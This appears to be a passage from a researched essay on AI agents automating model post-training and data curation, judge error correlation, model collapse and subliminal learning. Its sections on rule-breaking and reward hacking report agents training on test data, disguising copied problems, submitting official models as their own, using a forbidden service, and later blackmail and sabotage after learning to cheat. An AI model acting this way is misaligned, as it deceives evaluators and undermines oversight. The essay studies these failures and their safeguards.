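Closing the whole gap on any benchmark is therefore worth the same 6.2 points, whether the gap is 28 points wide or 84. The base models scored 7.5% overall and the official models 51.1%. The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 working in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reached 23.2%. The last column below shows how much of each gap it closed:

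| Benchmark | Base models | Opus 4.6's models | Official models | Gap closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 89% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 61% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 31% |
| Health advice (part of HealthBench) | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 28% |
| Short coding problems (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 20% |
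| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 12% |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 9% |

Function calling means writing a request to a piece of software in a strict format, which a model can learn from examples. The function-calling benchmark alone accounted for more than a third of Opus 4.6's overall improvement.

The science result looks better than it is. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. The base models scored below that because they often failed to answer in the required form. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the base models' prompts, the overall score rose from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training. A better prompt could therefore have achieved much of what the agents did in ten hours. Rank and colleagues expect an agent can reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching a model to follow instructions and format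 its answers, but that getting from there to 50% is much harder.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions for the HumanEval test. It found public coding data and wrote a filter to keep out more than 70 functions that appear in the test. It then started training on 203,178 examples, which would have taken almost 15 hours. The job timed out after nearly six hours, leaving the agent less than four. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and added a missing configuration file, and the model scored 28.7%. A last run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The agent recovered well from its mistake, but an experienced engineer would probably have estimated the training time before starting.

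Agents sometimes beat the official models on a single benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google had trained its model for conversation, coding, safety and many languages, while the agent trained for one test. So agents can tune a model for a narrow job, but it's unclear from this result whether they could produce a good general assistant.

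Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%. The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9% for the best agent. In November 2026, *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) listed official scores of 32.0% for Kimi K3 and 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 closed 60% of the gap between the base and official models, up from 36% for Opus 4.6. It also passed the 30% that Rank and colleagues thought an agent could reach mostly by fixing formats.

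### How agents broke the rules

GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained base models on the function-calling test itself, affecting three of the four. The website that hosts the benchmark labels a file of test questions "train", and the agent often didn't notice what the file contained. The same agent produced the 89% result, so that score deserves some caution, even though it apparently passed the judge's check.

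Other agents cheated without that excuse. MiniMax M2.5 put all 448 GPQA questions in its training data, repeated ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems into its training data and changed the function names slightly. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official model instead and admitted this in its notes.

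Long sessions caused a different problem. About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it must not use OpenAI's paid service to generate training data. At about seven hours, after repeated failures, it used the service anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had dropped out of the model's context.

When Rank and colleagues extended the evaluation to more agents, the judge flagged 23 cases of contamination across five of them. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of these, in 84 runs. Since it was also the best agent, they suggest that more capable agents break the rules more often. The evidence for this is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, with 21.6%, and had no violations, while some of the weakest agents had several.

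The hardest cases to judge are those where the agent did something close to ordinary data work. Opus 4.6 looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed and generated training data for those failures. Data teams do this too, but they should measure the result on separate questions. In PostTrainBench, agents can run the target benchmark while they work, as Opus 4.5 did with 150 HumanEval problems. An agent can therefore fit its data to the test without copying any questions.

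### Better procedures, reviewers and practice

Many failed runs came from poor experimental habits, such as training on badly formatted data or losing track of which model to test. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turns the habits of experienced engineers into written procedures and ready-made tools. The agent has to use one training framework and try a small run before a large one. After each evaluation, it saves 15 random answers with their scores, decides whether the failures come from the data, the training or the prompt format, and records the experiment in a log.

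With these procedures, GPT-5.4's overall score rose from 23.2% to 26.9%, and the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 12.1% to 19.6%. The procedures also led GPT-5.4 to do more data work. When Yu and colleagues removed their data part, the agent cleaned data less often and generated synthetic data 4 times instead of 22.

They also measured what each part contributed, using only the Qwen3-4B base model:

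| Version | Score |
|---|---:|
| All procedures | 32.6% |
| Without the data part | 29.1% |
| Without logging and planning | 24.1% |
| Without the evaluation part | 24.0% |
| Without the training part | 20.2% |
| No procedures at all | 26.7% |

Three of the reduced versions did worse than the agent with no procedures. The parts may depend on one another, so that removing one leaves the agent with instructions that no longer fit together. The scores may also vary a lot by chance. In the original benchmark, GPT-5.4's overall score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across three runs, and its score on a single base model would probably vary more. The table is therefore weak evidence that training procedures matter more than data procedures.

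*RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several agents. Workers try different approaches in parallel, reviewers check the workers' claims against their experiment records, and a main agent decides which approaches to continue. The software allows only certain actions and records each one. Workers see their total scores but not the test questions. Reviewers can see detailed results but leave test questions and answers out of their reports. These restrictions make it harder to copy the test, though a reviewer's advice could still steer the training data towards it.

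Du and colleagues had Kimi K3 run their system and several others on Qwen3-4B. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, RSI-Master scored 54.5%, the next best system 46.5% and the official model 66.5%. These figures are not comparable with PostTrainBench's overall scores, because they use a plain average, only one base model and a set-up in which the untrained model scored 28.1%. Without the reviewers, the average fell to 44.7% and the health score from 35.8% to 16.1%. An independent check of each result seems to help the agents choose what to try next, although the difference again includes some chance variation.

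The restricted software also reduced cheating. The share of experiment submissions with at least one violation fell from 32.9% to 10.5% in Codex and from 8.2% to 4.7% in Claude Code. Codex's average score hardly changed, from 43.3% to 43.5%, even though it broke fewer rules. RSI-Master's rate was zero, but Du and colleagues checked only for the twelve kinds of violation they had defined.

Gao and colleagues trained a model to do post-training. Their software found datasets through research papers and an evaluation platform and turned these datasets into 281 practice environments. Stronger models worked in these environments for up to five hours at a time. Gao and colleagues kept 324 sessions in which the agent avoided a list of known mistakes and produced a better model. Fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on these sessions raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1% to 30.0%, about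 level with the much larger GLM-5.2.

Both conditions for keeping a session mattered. On a shorter version of the benchmark with 12 combinations, the Qwen agent scored 53.3% after training on sessions that met both. It scored 30.7% when Gao and colleagues checked only for mistakes, which can let through sessions that didn't improve the model. It scored 26.1% when they checked only for improvement, which can let through sessions with mistakes.

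The filter also narrowed what the agent learned. Sessions on difficult mathematics rarely improved the target model, so the filter removed most of them, and the trained agent then made no gain on AIME in the short version. A data selector can narrow a training set in a similar way. The 35-billion-parameter agent improved only models much smaller than itself, and Gao and colleagues have not tried using it to train its own successor.

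In the same set-up, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4%, higher than any official score Gao and colleagues list. They used a less powerful processor than an H100, but gave the agents the *AutoTrainess* procedures and a collection of datasets downloaded in advance, including data that other agents had used in published runs. These differences from the official set-up may not matter much, since GPT-5.5 scored 27.8% here and 27.2% officially. In 10 of its 28 runs, DeepSeek's agent also used a larger model as a teacher. The rules allow this, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did it. Some of DeepSeek's lead therefore comes from copying a stronger model's answers, which works only while a stronger model exists.

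### Choosing data from a fixed pool

In PostTrainBench, good data and good training both raise the score. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of data in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* by fixing the model, the training method and the benchmarks, so the agent could change only the data. In the main experiment of their Curation-Bench, an agent chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The agent had ten rounds, and after each one it saw the trained model's scores on eight benchmarks and could revise its selection. A program rejected any selection that overlapped with the test questions.

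| How the examples were chosen | Number of examples | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training | 0 | 28.8 |
| At random, mean of ten draws | 10,000 | 31.9 |
| At random, best of ten draws | 10,000 | 32.5 |
| ICONS, a published recipe | 10,000 | 33.3 |
| LESS, a published recipe | 10,000 | 33.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 10,000 | 33.7 |
| Claude Code, with instructions to adapt published methods | 10,000 | 34.0 |
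| ICONS | 100,000 | 34.5 |
| The whole pool | 665,000 | 37.1 |

Each agent's score is its best round in a session, averaged over several sessions. The fairest random comparison is therefore the best of ten random draws, which Claude Code beat by 1.2 points. Claude Code matched LESS, a human-designed recipe that estimates how much each example would help on the target tasks. LESS takes about as much computing as ten rounds of the agent's work. The other agents did slightly worse. Codex scored 33.3, and Kimi K2.5 scored 32.8, below both ICONS and LESS.

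The agents reached these scores with fairly simple choices. In one session, Claude Code began by balancing the sources of the images and scored 33.06. It spent most of the next nine rounds moving a few hundred examples from one source to another, and finished at 33.74. On average, it tried a new kind of strategy in 27% of rounds. Kang and colleagues then gave it a list of other strategies, such as removing duplicates or choosing examples by difficulty. With the list, it tried new kinds in 43% of rounds, but its best score didn't improve.

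It changed more when the agent had to begin every round with a published method, then implement and adapt it. In the best session, which scored 34.9, the agent chose examples with a high loss, meaning that the model predicted their answers badly, then dropped the most extreme ones because they were probably noise. Kang and colleagues conclude that the agent beat published recipes that use ten times as much data. The best session did, but the sessions ranged from 32.6 to 34.9, and their mean of 34.0 is slightly below the scores of the two recipes with 100,000 examples (34.1 and 34.5).

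Kang and colleagues also tried requiring the agent to state its evidence and a hypothesis before each change. The share of rounds with a well-supported reason rose from 57% to 91%, but the average score fell to 32.9. Claude Opus 4.7 was both the model behind the agent and the judge of whether its reasons were well supported, so the 91% may be too high.

The agent did best in a second experiment, where it selected image-caption pairs for pretraining a small image model. It scored 0.166, compared with 0.147 for the best published filter and 0.134 for training on all the data. Selection was especially valuable here because much of the pool made the model worse.

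Choosing from a pool is only part of a data team's job. In RSIBench-Data, an agent runs the whole data cycle and can commission new material. Luo and colleagues point out that a separate, fixed model writes the training content, and that the agent submits training settings along with its data. The final score therefore doesn't measure how well the agent itself can write a task.

### Writing one usable task

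AutoDataBench tests only task writing. Luo and colleagues picked 24 tasks in command-line work, science and office automation, and had the target model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempt each one six times. Claude Opus 5 read the transcripts and listed about five habits that caused failures or near misses. For example, when two documents conflict, the target model may follow the newer one without checking whether it replaces the older one.

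The agent under test then becomes the author. It sees the original task and the six transcripts but not the analyst's list, and has 45 minutes to write a new task that provokes the same habits. It may run the target model on its drafts. Afterwards the target model attempts the finished task six times, and a judge, again Claude Opus 5, reads the transcripts. The score is

score = gate × difficulty × quality

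The gate is 0 if the task has any of eight serious defects and 1 otherwise. The defects include having a verifier that never checks the answer, having an answer the solver can look up, and being a copy of the original task with new names and numbers.

Difficulty is 1 if the target model's pass rate lies between 0.125 and 0.75, and 0 otherwise. With six attempts, this means one to four successes.

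Quality measures how many of the listed habits had a chance to appear. If the list has N habits that the judge can assess, the task earns full marks for covering 60% of them, rounded up:

quality = min(1, habits covered / ⌈0.6 N⌉)

Luo and colleagues don't require a task to cover the whole list, because in an early trial every task that did was a copy of the original.

Suppose the original is the date-parsing task and the agent writes a currency converter with a similar trap. The target model passes two of six attempts, and the judge finds that the task tested two of five habits. Full marks require testing three habits, so the score is 1 × 1 × 2/3, or 0.67. If the target model had passed all six attempts, the score would be 0 no matter how well the task was written.

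Each agent wrote two tasks for each original, or 48 in total:

| Author | In the difficulty band | Of these, free of defects | Quality | Score | Cost per usable task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3% | 90.0% | 0.967 | 0.184 | $11.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.3% | 100.0% | 0.833 | 0.177 | $27.69 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14.6% | 100.0% | 0.952 | 0.139 | $10.49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.7% | 90.0% | 0.700 | 0.130 | $18.69 |
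| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.0% | 41.7% | 0.931 | 0.097 | $4.81 |

The agents were good at provoking the right habits, but between 75% and 85% of their tasks fell outside the difficulty band. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was writing tasks for itself, hit the band most often, but 7 of its 12 tasks there had a serious defect. Copying a task that the target model sometimes solves is an easy way to hit the band, because the copy will probably be about as hard as the original.

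No agent was best in every field. Qwen3.8-Max came first on command-line tasks and scored zero on office automation. With only eight original tasks in each field, some of these differences may be chance, but a team would be wise to test an agent in the team's own field before having it write thousands of tasks.

A usable task took between 202 and 410 minutes of agent time, because most attempts failed. The costs in the table cover only the author's model calls, not the target model's attempts or the judge. They are far below the $100 that Greenblatt assumed for a cheap environment. AutoDataBench never trains a model on these tasks, so it is unknown whether they are worth as much. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether a task that provokes a bad habit also helps to correct it.

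### Why difficulty has to be measured

An author can check most of a task by reading it or running the reference solution. The pass rate depends on the model, so the author has to run that model on the task to measure it.

One of Kimi K3's successful tasks shows why it is difficult to guess how hard a task will be for the target model. In the original task, the target model had to find an email from a customer and post a summary, and it succeeded every time. In Kimi's version, it had to read ten alert emails about technical faults and work out which critical faults were still open. The instruction explained the rules, including that the latest email about a fault decides its status. The target model passed only two of six attempts, although a reader might expect a strong model to manage this easily.

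Agents often made the opposite mistake of building a trap into a task and then explaining it in the instruction, to be fair to the solver. In the date-parsing task, an equivalent would be adding "the error affects every date whose day is 12 or lower". That sentence would keep the target model from showing its habit of repairing only the quoted case, and all six attempts might pass. Agents also tried to make tasks harder by adding steps and tightening limits, although the target model's difficulty was with making a decision. Others tested a draft once, made a large change and delivered the new version without testing it.

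Even the official six attempts give only a rough measurement. If the true pass rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of one to four successes is

1 − (1 − p)⁶ − 6p⁵(1 − p) − p⁶

A task's chance of landing in the band is highest, at 91%, when its true pass rate is about 40%. So even an author that judged difficulty perfectly would not average a perfect score. A task with a true pass rate of 5% would still land in the band about 26% of the time, and one with a rate of 90% would do so about 11% of the time. More attempts per task would reduce these errors but take more computing.

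Time limits how often an agent can test the tasks it writes. If one attempt by the target model takes half an hour, an agent with 45 minutes can test a draft but not the revised version. When Luo and colleagues gave Kimi K3 180 minutes, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, and it improved in all three fields. They also set it to its highest reasoning effort, so the extra time may not explain the whole gain, and they treat the result only as evidence of the effect's direction. With more time, the agent produced more usable tasks, and the cost of each barely changed, from $11.88 to $12.62.

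### Which steps need more time, computing or people

Agents now handle the mechanical parts of the cycle well. In Curation-Bench, fewer than 10 of more than 500 rounds crashed for reasons within the agent's control. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the stronger agents completed at least one training run in each of the 28 combinations. AutoDataBench's quality scores show that agents can also read a model's failures and aim new tasks at them. Agents also quickly fix answers in the wrong format.

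Agents are weaker at deciding when to try something different. Every agent that Rank and colleagues studied relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and some wrote up to ten versions of the same training script. Only Claude agents ever added reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues found that agents working on data likewise adjusted their first workable idea instead of testing another. People improved the results by writing procedures for the agent or requiring it to use a new method.

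Extra time helps only if the agent uses it to learn something. Many PostTrainBench agents stopped long before the ten-hour limit, and Rank and colleagues gave up on 20-hour runs for this reason. Opus 4.5's results levelled off after about five hours. RSI-Master, which has reviewers to suggest new directions, gained 6.4 points between the sixth and twelfth hours, while Claude Code gained 1.8. Average scores in Curation-Bench kept rising up to 50 rounds, the longest sessions Kang and colleagues tried.

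Each of those rounds requires a training run, so this approach uses a lot of computing. In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 made 586 training attempts across the 28 combinations, or about 21 per combination, and only 19% improved the result. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made 202 attempts, of which 49% improved it. Rank and colleagues put the price of ten hours on an H100 at about $30, so wasted runs hardly matter on a model with 4 billion parameters. RSI-Master also worked on a 35-billion-parameter model. Its version scored higher than the official one on a coding benchmark (41.2% to 37.4%) but lower on competition mathematics (73.3% to 83.3%). None of these studies post-trained a model as large as a laboratory's best. A team can't afford 21 attempts at that size, so it matters much more whether the agent, or the person directing it, chooses the right experiment first.

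## How errors spread when models check models

When agents run the data cycle, people read only a small part of the training data, and models do most of the checking. In human data teams, a contractor and a reviewer usually have different backgrounds, so one often notices what the other missed. Language models, however, have learned from much the same text, so the generator, selector, judge and checker can all make the same mistake. It then passes every filter, and the next model trains on it.

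In a hypothetical version of the date-parsing task, all four models assume that Canadian invoices always put the day first, although Canadian businesses use several formats. The generator builds this rule into the task, its reference solution and its tests, so the solution passes. The target model follows the rule in three of eight attempts, which puts the task within the difficulty band. The judge approves the task, and the checker reports no problems. After training, the target model makes the mistake more consistently, and it may then write tasks for its successor.

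Filtering can hide errors that all the models share. In a set of 1,000 new tasks, 80 might contain one-off errors and 20 might contain a shared error. If three independent filters each catch 70% of the one-off errors, only about two of those remain, along with all 20 shared ones. The share of faulty tasks falls from 10% to about 2%, but no filter in the system can catch nine in ten of the remaining faults.

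### Three judges, or one judge three times

In the earlier example, a judge that is right 90% of the time graded 1,000 attempts, of which 100 were correct. Only half of the answers it accepted were correct. Developers could instead use three such judges and take the majority verdict. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

The panel then accepts about 97 of the correct answers and 25 of the 900 wrong ones, so about 79% of the accepted answers are correct. If the three judges always make identical errors, that share stays at 50% and the grading costs three times as much.

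Real judges fall somewhere between full independence and full agreement. In a simple model, all three judges give the same verdict with probability ρ and otherwise decide independently, which makes ρ the correlation between their errors. About 72% of the accepted answers are correct when ρ is 0.2, and about 60% when ρ is 0.56.

The second value comes from a real panel. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test with known preferred answers. In a separate experiment, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Both convert the average correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

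equivalent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Panel | Error correlation | Equivalent judges | Average judge's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 | 87% | 88.2% |
| Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| All eleven models above | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |
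| Kohli's nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 | 68% | 72.0% |

Three independent judges, each 92% accurate, would reach about 98% by majority vote. The real panel was only slightly more accurate than its average member, even though its models came from three companies. The equivalent number measures information and doesn't directly predict accuracy, which is why the eleven-model panel has the highest number but is slightly less accurate than the best three models.

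Kohli estimates that his nine judges would have reached about 94% accuracy if their errors had been independent, but the panel did no better than its best member, which scored 71.8%. He defines the right answer as the most common label among 100 people, and people disagree on many of his examples, so some of the answers he counts as errors may be reasonable readings. But in his analysis, shared difficulty explains only about 7% of the shortfall.

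This problem persists as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

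Some of this agreement comes from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked for questions on which nearly all of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and found that in some cases the test was flawed.

Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The judge overrates weaker models because it marks the mistakes they share with it as correct. It underrates stronger models because it marks their correct answers as wrong when its own answers are incorrect. In a training loop, this second error could penalise the target model when it surpasses its judge.

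Shared errors can also lead a team to keep a bad data recipe. If ten judges with shared errors compare two models on 100 questions, their 1,000 votes are not independent. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, treating the votes as independent produced a statistically significant difference, while a test that counted each question once did not.

### Losing variety

Suppose 1% of real invoices use an unusual date format. A generator that imitates real invoices perfectly will still produce a set of 100 without that format 37% of the time. A model trained only on such a set never sees the format, so it probably won't include it in the data it generates to train the next model.

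*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses the term model collapse for the decline in performance as generative models train on more and more synthetic data from earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 in *The Curse of Recursion*, which showed that models eventually deteriorate when each new one trains only on the output of earlier ones.

The main reply is that developers can keep the old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), each generation's synthetic data is added to the original real data and all earlier synthetic data. The paper argues that this prevents collapse rather than just delaying it.

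A small calculation shows why. Suppose each "model" only estimates an average from a batch of data, and the first estimate has an error variance of v. If every new model trains only on a fresh batch from the last one, each generation adds another v, so the variance reaches 10v after ten generations. If the data accumulates, the newest batch is only one part in g of the data at generation g and adds just v/g². The total is

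v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)

This is 1.55v after ten generations and never exceeds (π²/6)v, about 1.64v. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from this limit.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The two sides are partly answering different questions. One experiment in *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture with purely real data while holding the total at 500 examples, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. A team could instead keep all its real data and add synthetic examples. *Position* (2025), a paper on what researchers mean by model collapse, points out that when data accumulates, the error doesn't grow without limit, even though the real share falls towards zero.

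For post-training, the evidence is fairly reassuring about collapse but less so about quality. A team can store its human-written tasks and reuse them at almost no cost. It can also give the generator new source documents and run the code it writes. The averaging example includes neither. But the error in that example still settles about 64% above its starting value. Old data also can't supply formats or tools that appeared later, so someone has to keep collecting real examples.

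### Traits in unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reported a less obvious way for one model to pass a trait to another. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards every answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators. A "student" model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat.

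A reviewer who read every line of this data would find nothing about cats. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) explains that the transfer depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. If training ignores those positions, most of the effect disappears. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that the five most affected tokens in a sequence accounted for about 70% of the measured difference.

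In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and student also had to share a base model for traits to transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another open model. A Qwen student trained on an OLMo teacher's numbers named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. But when a laboratory uses one version of a model to prepare data for the next, the two may well share a base.

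Nief and colleagues reply that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a lightweight training method that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction. The correction's "rank" limits how complex it can be. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. In their tests, the effect disappeared when training could change all the weights. It also weakened or disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing.

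Their reply doesn't fully settle the matter. They studied small open models, while Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method isn't public. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites another group that also found the effect only with low-rank training, but took this as a clue to how the effect works, not a reason to dismiss it. The paper also cites evidence that ordinary language can carry a trait between different architectures, which number lists mostly failed to do.

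These experiments mostly concern harmless preferences in small models, so they are weak evidence that a dangerous trait would survive a laboratory's full training process. But they show that reading the data can't rule out the transfer of a trait. Using a generator with a different base model would reduce the risk, but a company may then have to depend on a competitor's model or a weaker one.

### When cheating carries over to other behaviour

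The best-documented of the three routes starts with a faulty grader. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning in coding environments that allowed reward hacking. The models learned to cheat the graders, and some then sabotaged safety research or reasoned about harmful goals, although neither behavior was part of the training tasks.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave 103 coding problems incorrect tests, so a correct solution would fail. A model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected answers, and its instructions included hints about both tricks. After 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt.

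Jose and Stastny then tested the models in situations unrelated to coding. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system to monitor it. In another, it could gain more influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misaligned behaviour increased as the models learned to cheat, but not in models that never learned to cheat. Models trained on a repaired version of the environment also remained well behaved.

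Changing the training instructions, a method called inoculation prompting, also helped. When the prompt presented cheating as acceptable in this exercise, the models still cheated but scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never learned to cheat. One explanation is that the model no longer associates cheating with being a bad actor. Jose and Stastny note that such prompts can make models learn to cheat faster, and that another replication found no measurable benefit.

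They also tried to give the model this attitude in advance. Claude models generated about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix loopholes. After training on them, the Llama model spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended this view in debates. But when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A data team that checked only the model's stated views would have concluded that the documents had worked.

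*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a milder result. OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on transcripts of reward hacking and found no misaligned answers on their main measure. They did find more activity in an internal feature linked to a "toxic persona", which they treat as a possible early warning. The model learned from transcripts rather than from being rewarded for its own cheating, which could explain some of the difference.

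The Llama experiment is also extreme, because honest work was never rewarded and the prompt mentioned the loopholes. Jose and Stastny didn't test a training set in which, say, 1% of the environments are faulty. Still, a faulty environment can evidently do more harm than teaching one bad coding habit, and agents that generate thousands of environments will produce some faulty ones.

### What the safeguards cost

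Running the code is the safeguard that depends least on a model's opinion. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, repairing the tests was enough to prevent the harm. But running the code can't reveal the mistake about Canadian invoices, because the same model wrote the tests and the solution. To catch it, the tests need expected values from another source, such as an accountant's records. Most of the effort therefore goes into obtaining independent answers and closing loopholes rather than running the tests.

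A judge from another model family is easier to arrange, but it helps less than developers might hope. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. The small models were much less accurate, though, so adding them to a panel improved the majority vote in some cases and worsened it in others.

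A second judge can still rule out some explanations for a result. In *Autodata*'s legal experiment, training on selected questions gave an advantage of 6.4 points when GPT-5 graded the answers and 5.0 when Kimi did, so the advantage didn't come from Kimi favouring its own data. This check required another model call for every grade, and it couldn't reveal legal errors that both models make.

Held-out tests labelled by people give a more independent check than tests written by models. In *Autodata*'s mathematics experiment, training on selected questions raised the small model's score by 3.20 points on held-out model-written questions, but by only 1.04 points on a human-labelled benchmark. A team with only the first test would have reported a gain about three times as large. The difference doesn't measure error alone, because the two tests cover different material.

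Human tests are expensive, and a model judge can only partly replace them if it is no better than the model under test. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that in this case no statistical correction can cut the number of human labels by more than half. For example, measuring an accuracy of about 90% to within three percentage points takes roughly 384 labels. At five minutes each, that is 32 hours of expert time, which such a judge could reduce to 16 hours at best. The limit would apply to a laboratory building the best model available, because it would have no better model to use as a judge.

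Teams can also have people review a random sample of the data. If 1% of the tasks contain an error that the reviewers would recognise, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those tasks. If only 0.1% contain it, the chance falls to 26%, and reviewers would have to read about 3,000 tasks to bring it back to 95%.

Some human review has to go to cases on which the judges agree, because judges can share errors. Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items, and about 29 of those verdicts were wrong. Sending people only the cases on which the judges disagree would save time but miss these errors.

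The last safeguard is to hide the model's reasoning from the grader. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of cheating. If the grader also scores the reasoning, training can teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behavior. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it does not show graders this reasoning.

The rule is hard to apply perfectly. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning during some of the training of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of whether this made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Even when developers follow the rule, a grader that sees only the final answer may reward a lucky guess or a hidden trick, so they need a second model to monitor the reasoning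 without affecting the reward.

### How much people still need to check

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that developers should build models that are good at doing research with people, instead of trying to remove people from AI research. They also want developers to create benchmarks and training data for that skill. They call this approach co-improvement and expect it to be faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement.

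They argue that collaboration between people and models would be faster because the two are currently good at different things, and because past breakthroughs needed both new data and new methods. For example, the ImageNet picture collection and the AlexNet network together changed image recognition. They argue that collaboration would also be safer because a person who takes part in every stage can correct the goal as well as the result, while an autonomous system may pursue a badly specified goal very efficiently.

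Both of them also worked on *Autodata*, whose April account applies the argument to training data. It says that removing people completely is "unlikely to be desirable" because data strongly affects a model's abilities and whether it behaves safely. They had practical reasons for caution. Some of their own agents had gamed the selection rule, as agents in PostTrainBench also did, and the agents that Luo and colleagues tested seldom wrote a usable task.

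The speed argument is weaker than the safety argument, because Weston and Foerster present no experiment that compares the two approaches. It also depends on models remaining worse than people at important parts of research, which Weston and Foerster expect to change. The safety argument would still hold if models caught up with people, but a person who approves thousands of tasks without understanding them adds little protection.

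The opposing view is that people should check samples and step in only when something is wrong. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) offers some support. The company had planned to systematically review a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the principles it wants Claude to follow. In October it reported that the review had found nothing its existing checks weren't already catching. A later repeat also flagged nothing, and Anthropic no longer runs the review routinely.

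Models can also be better than people at finding some kinds of fault. In a comparison reported on the same page, an automated system and participants in a public bounty programme all tried to get past Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days, while the bounty programme had taken weeks or months. Relying more on human checkers in such a case would probably have uncovered fewer faults.

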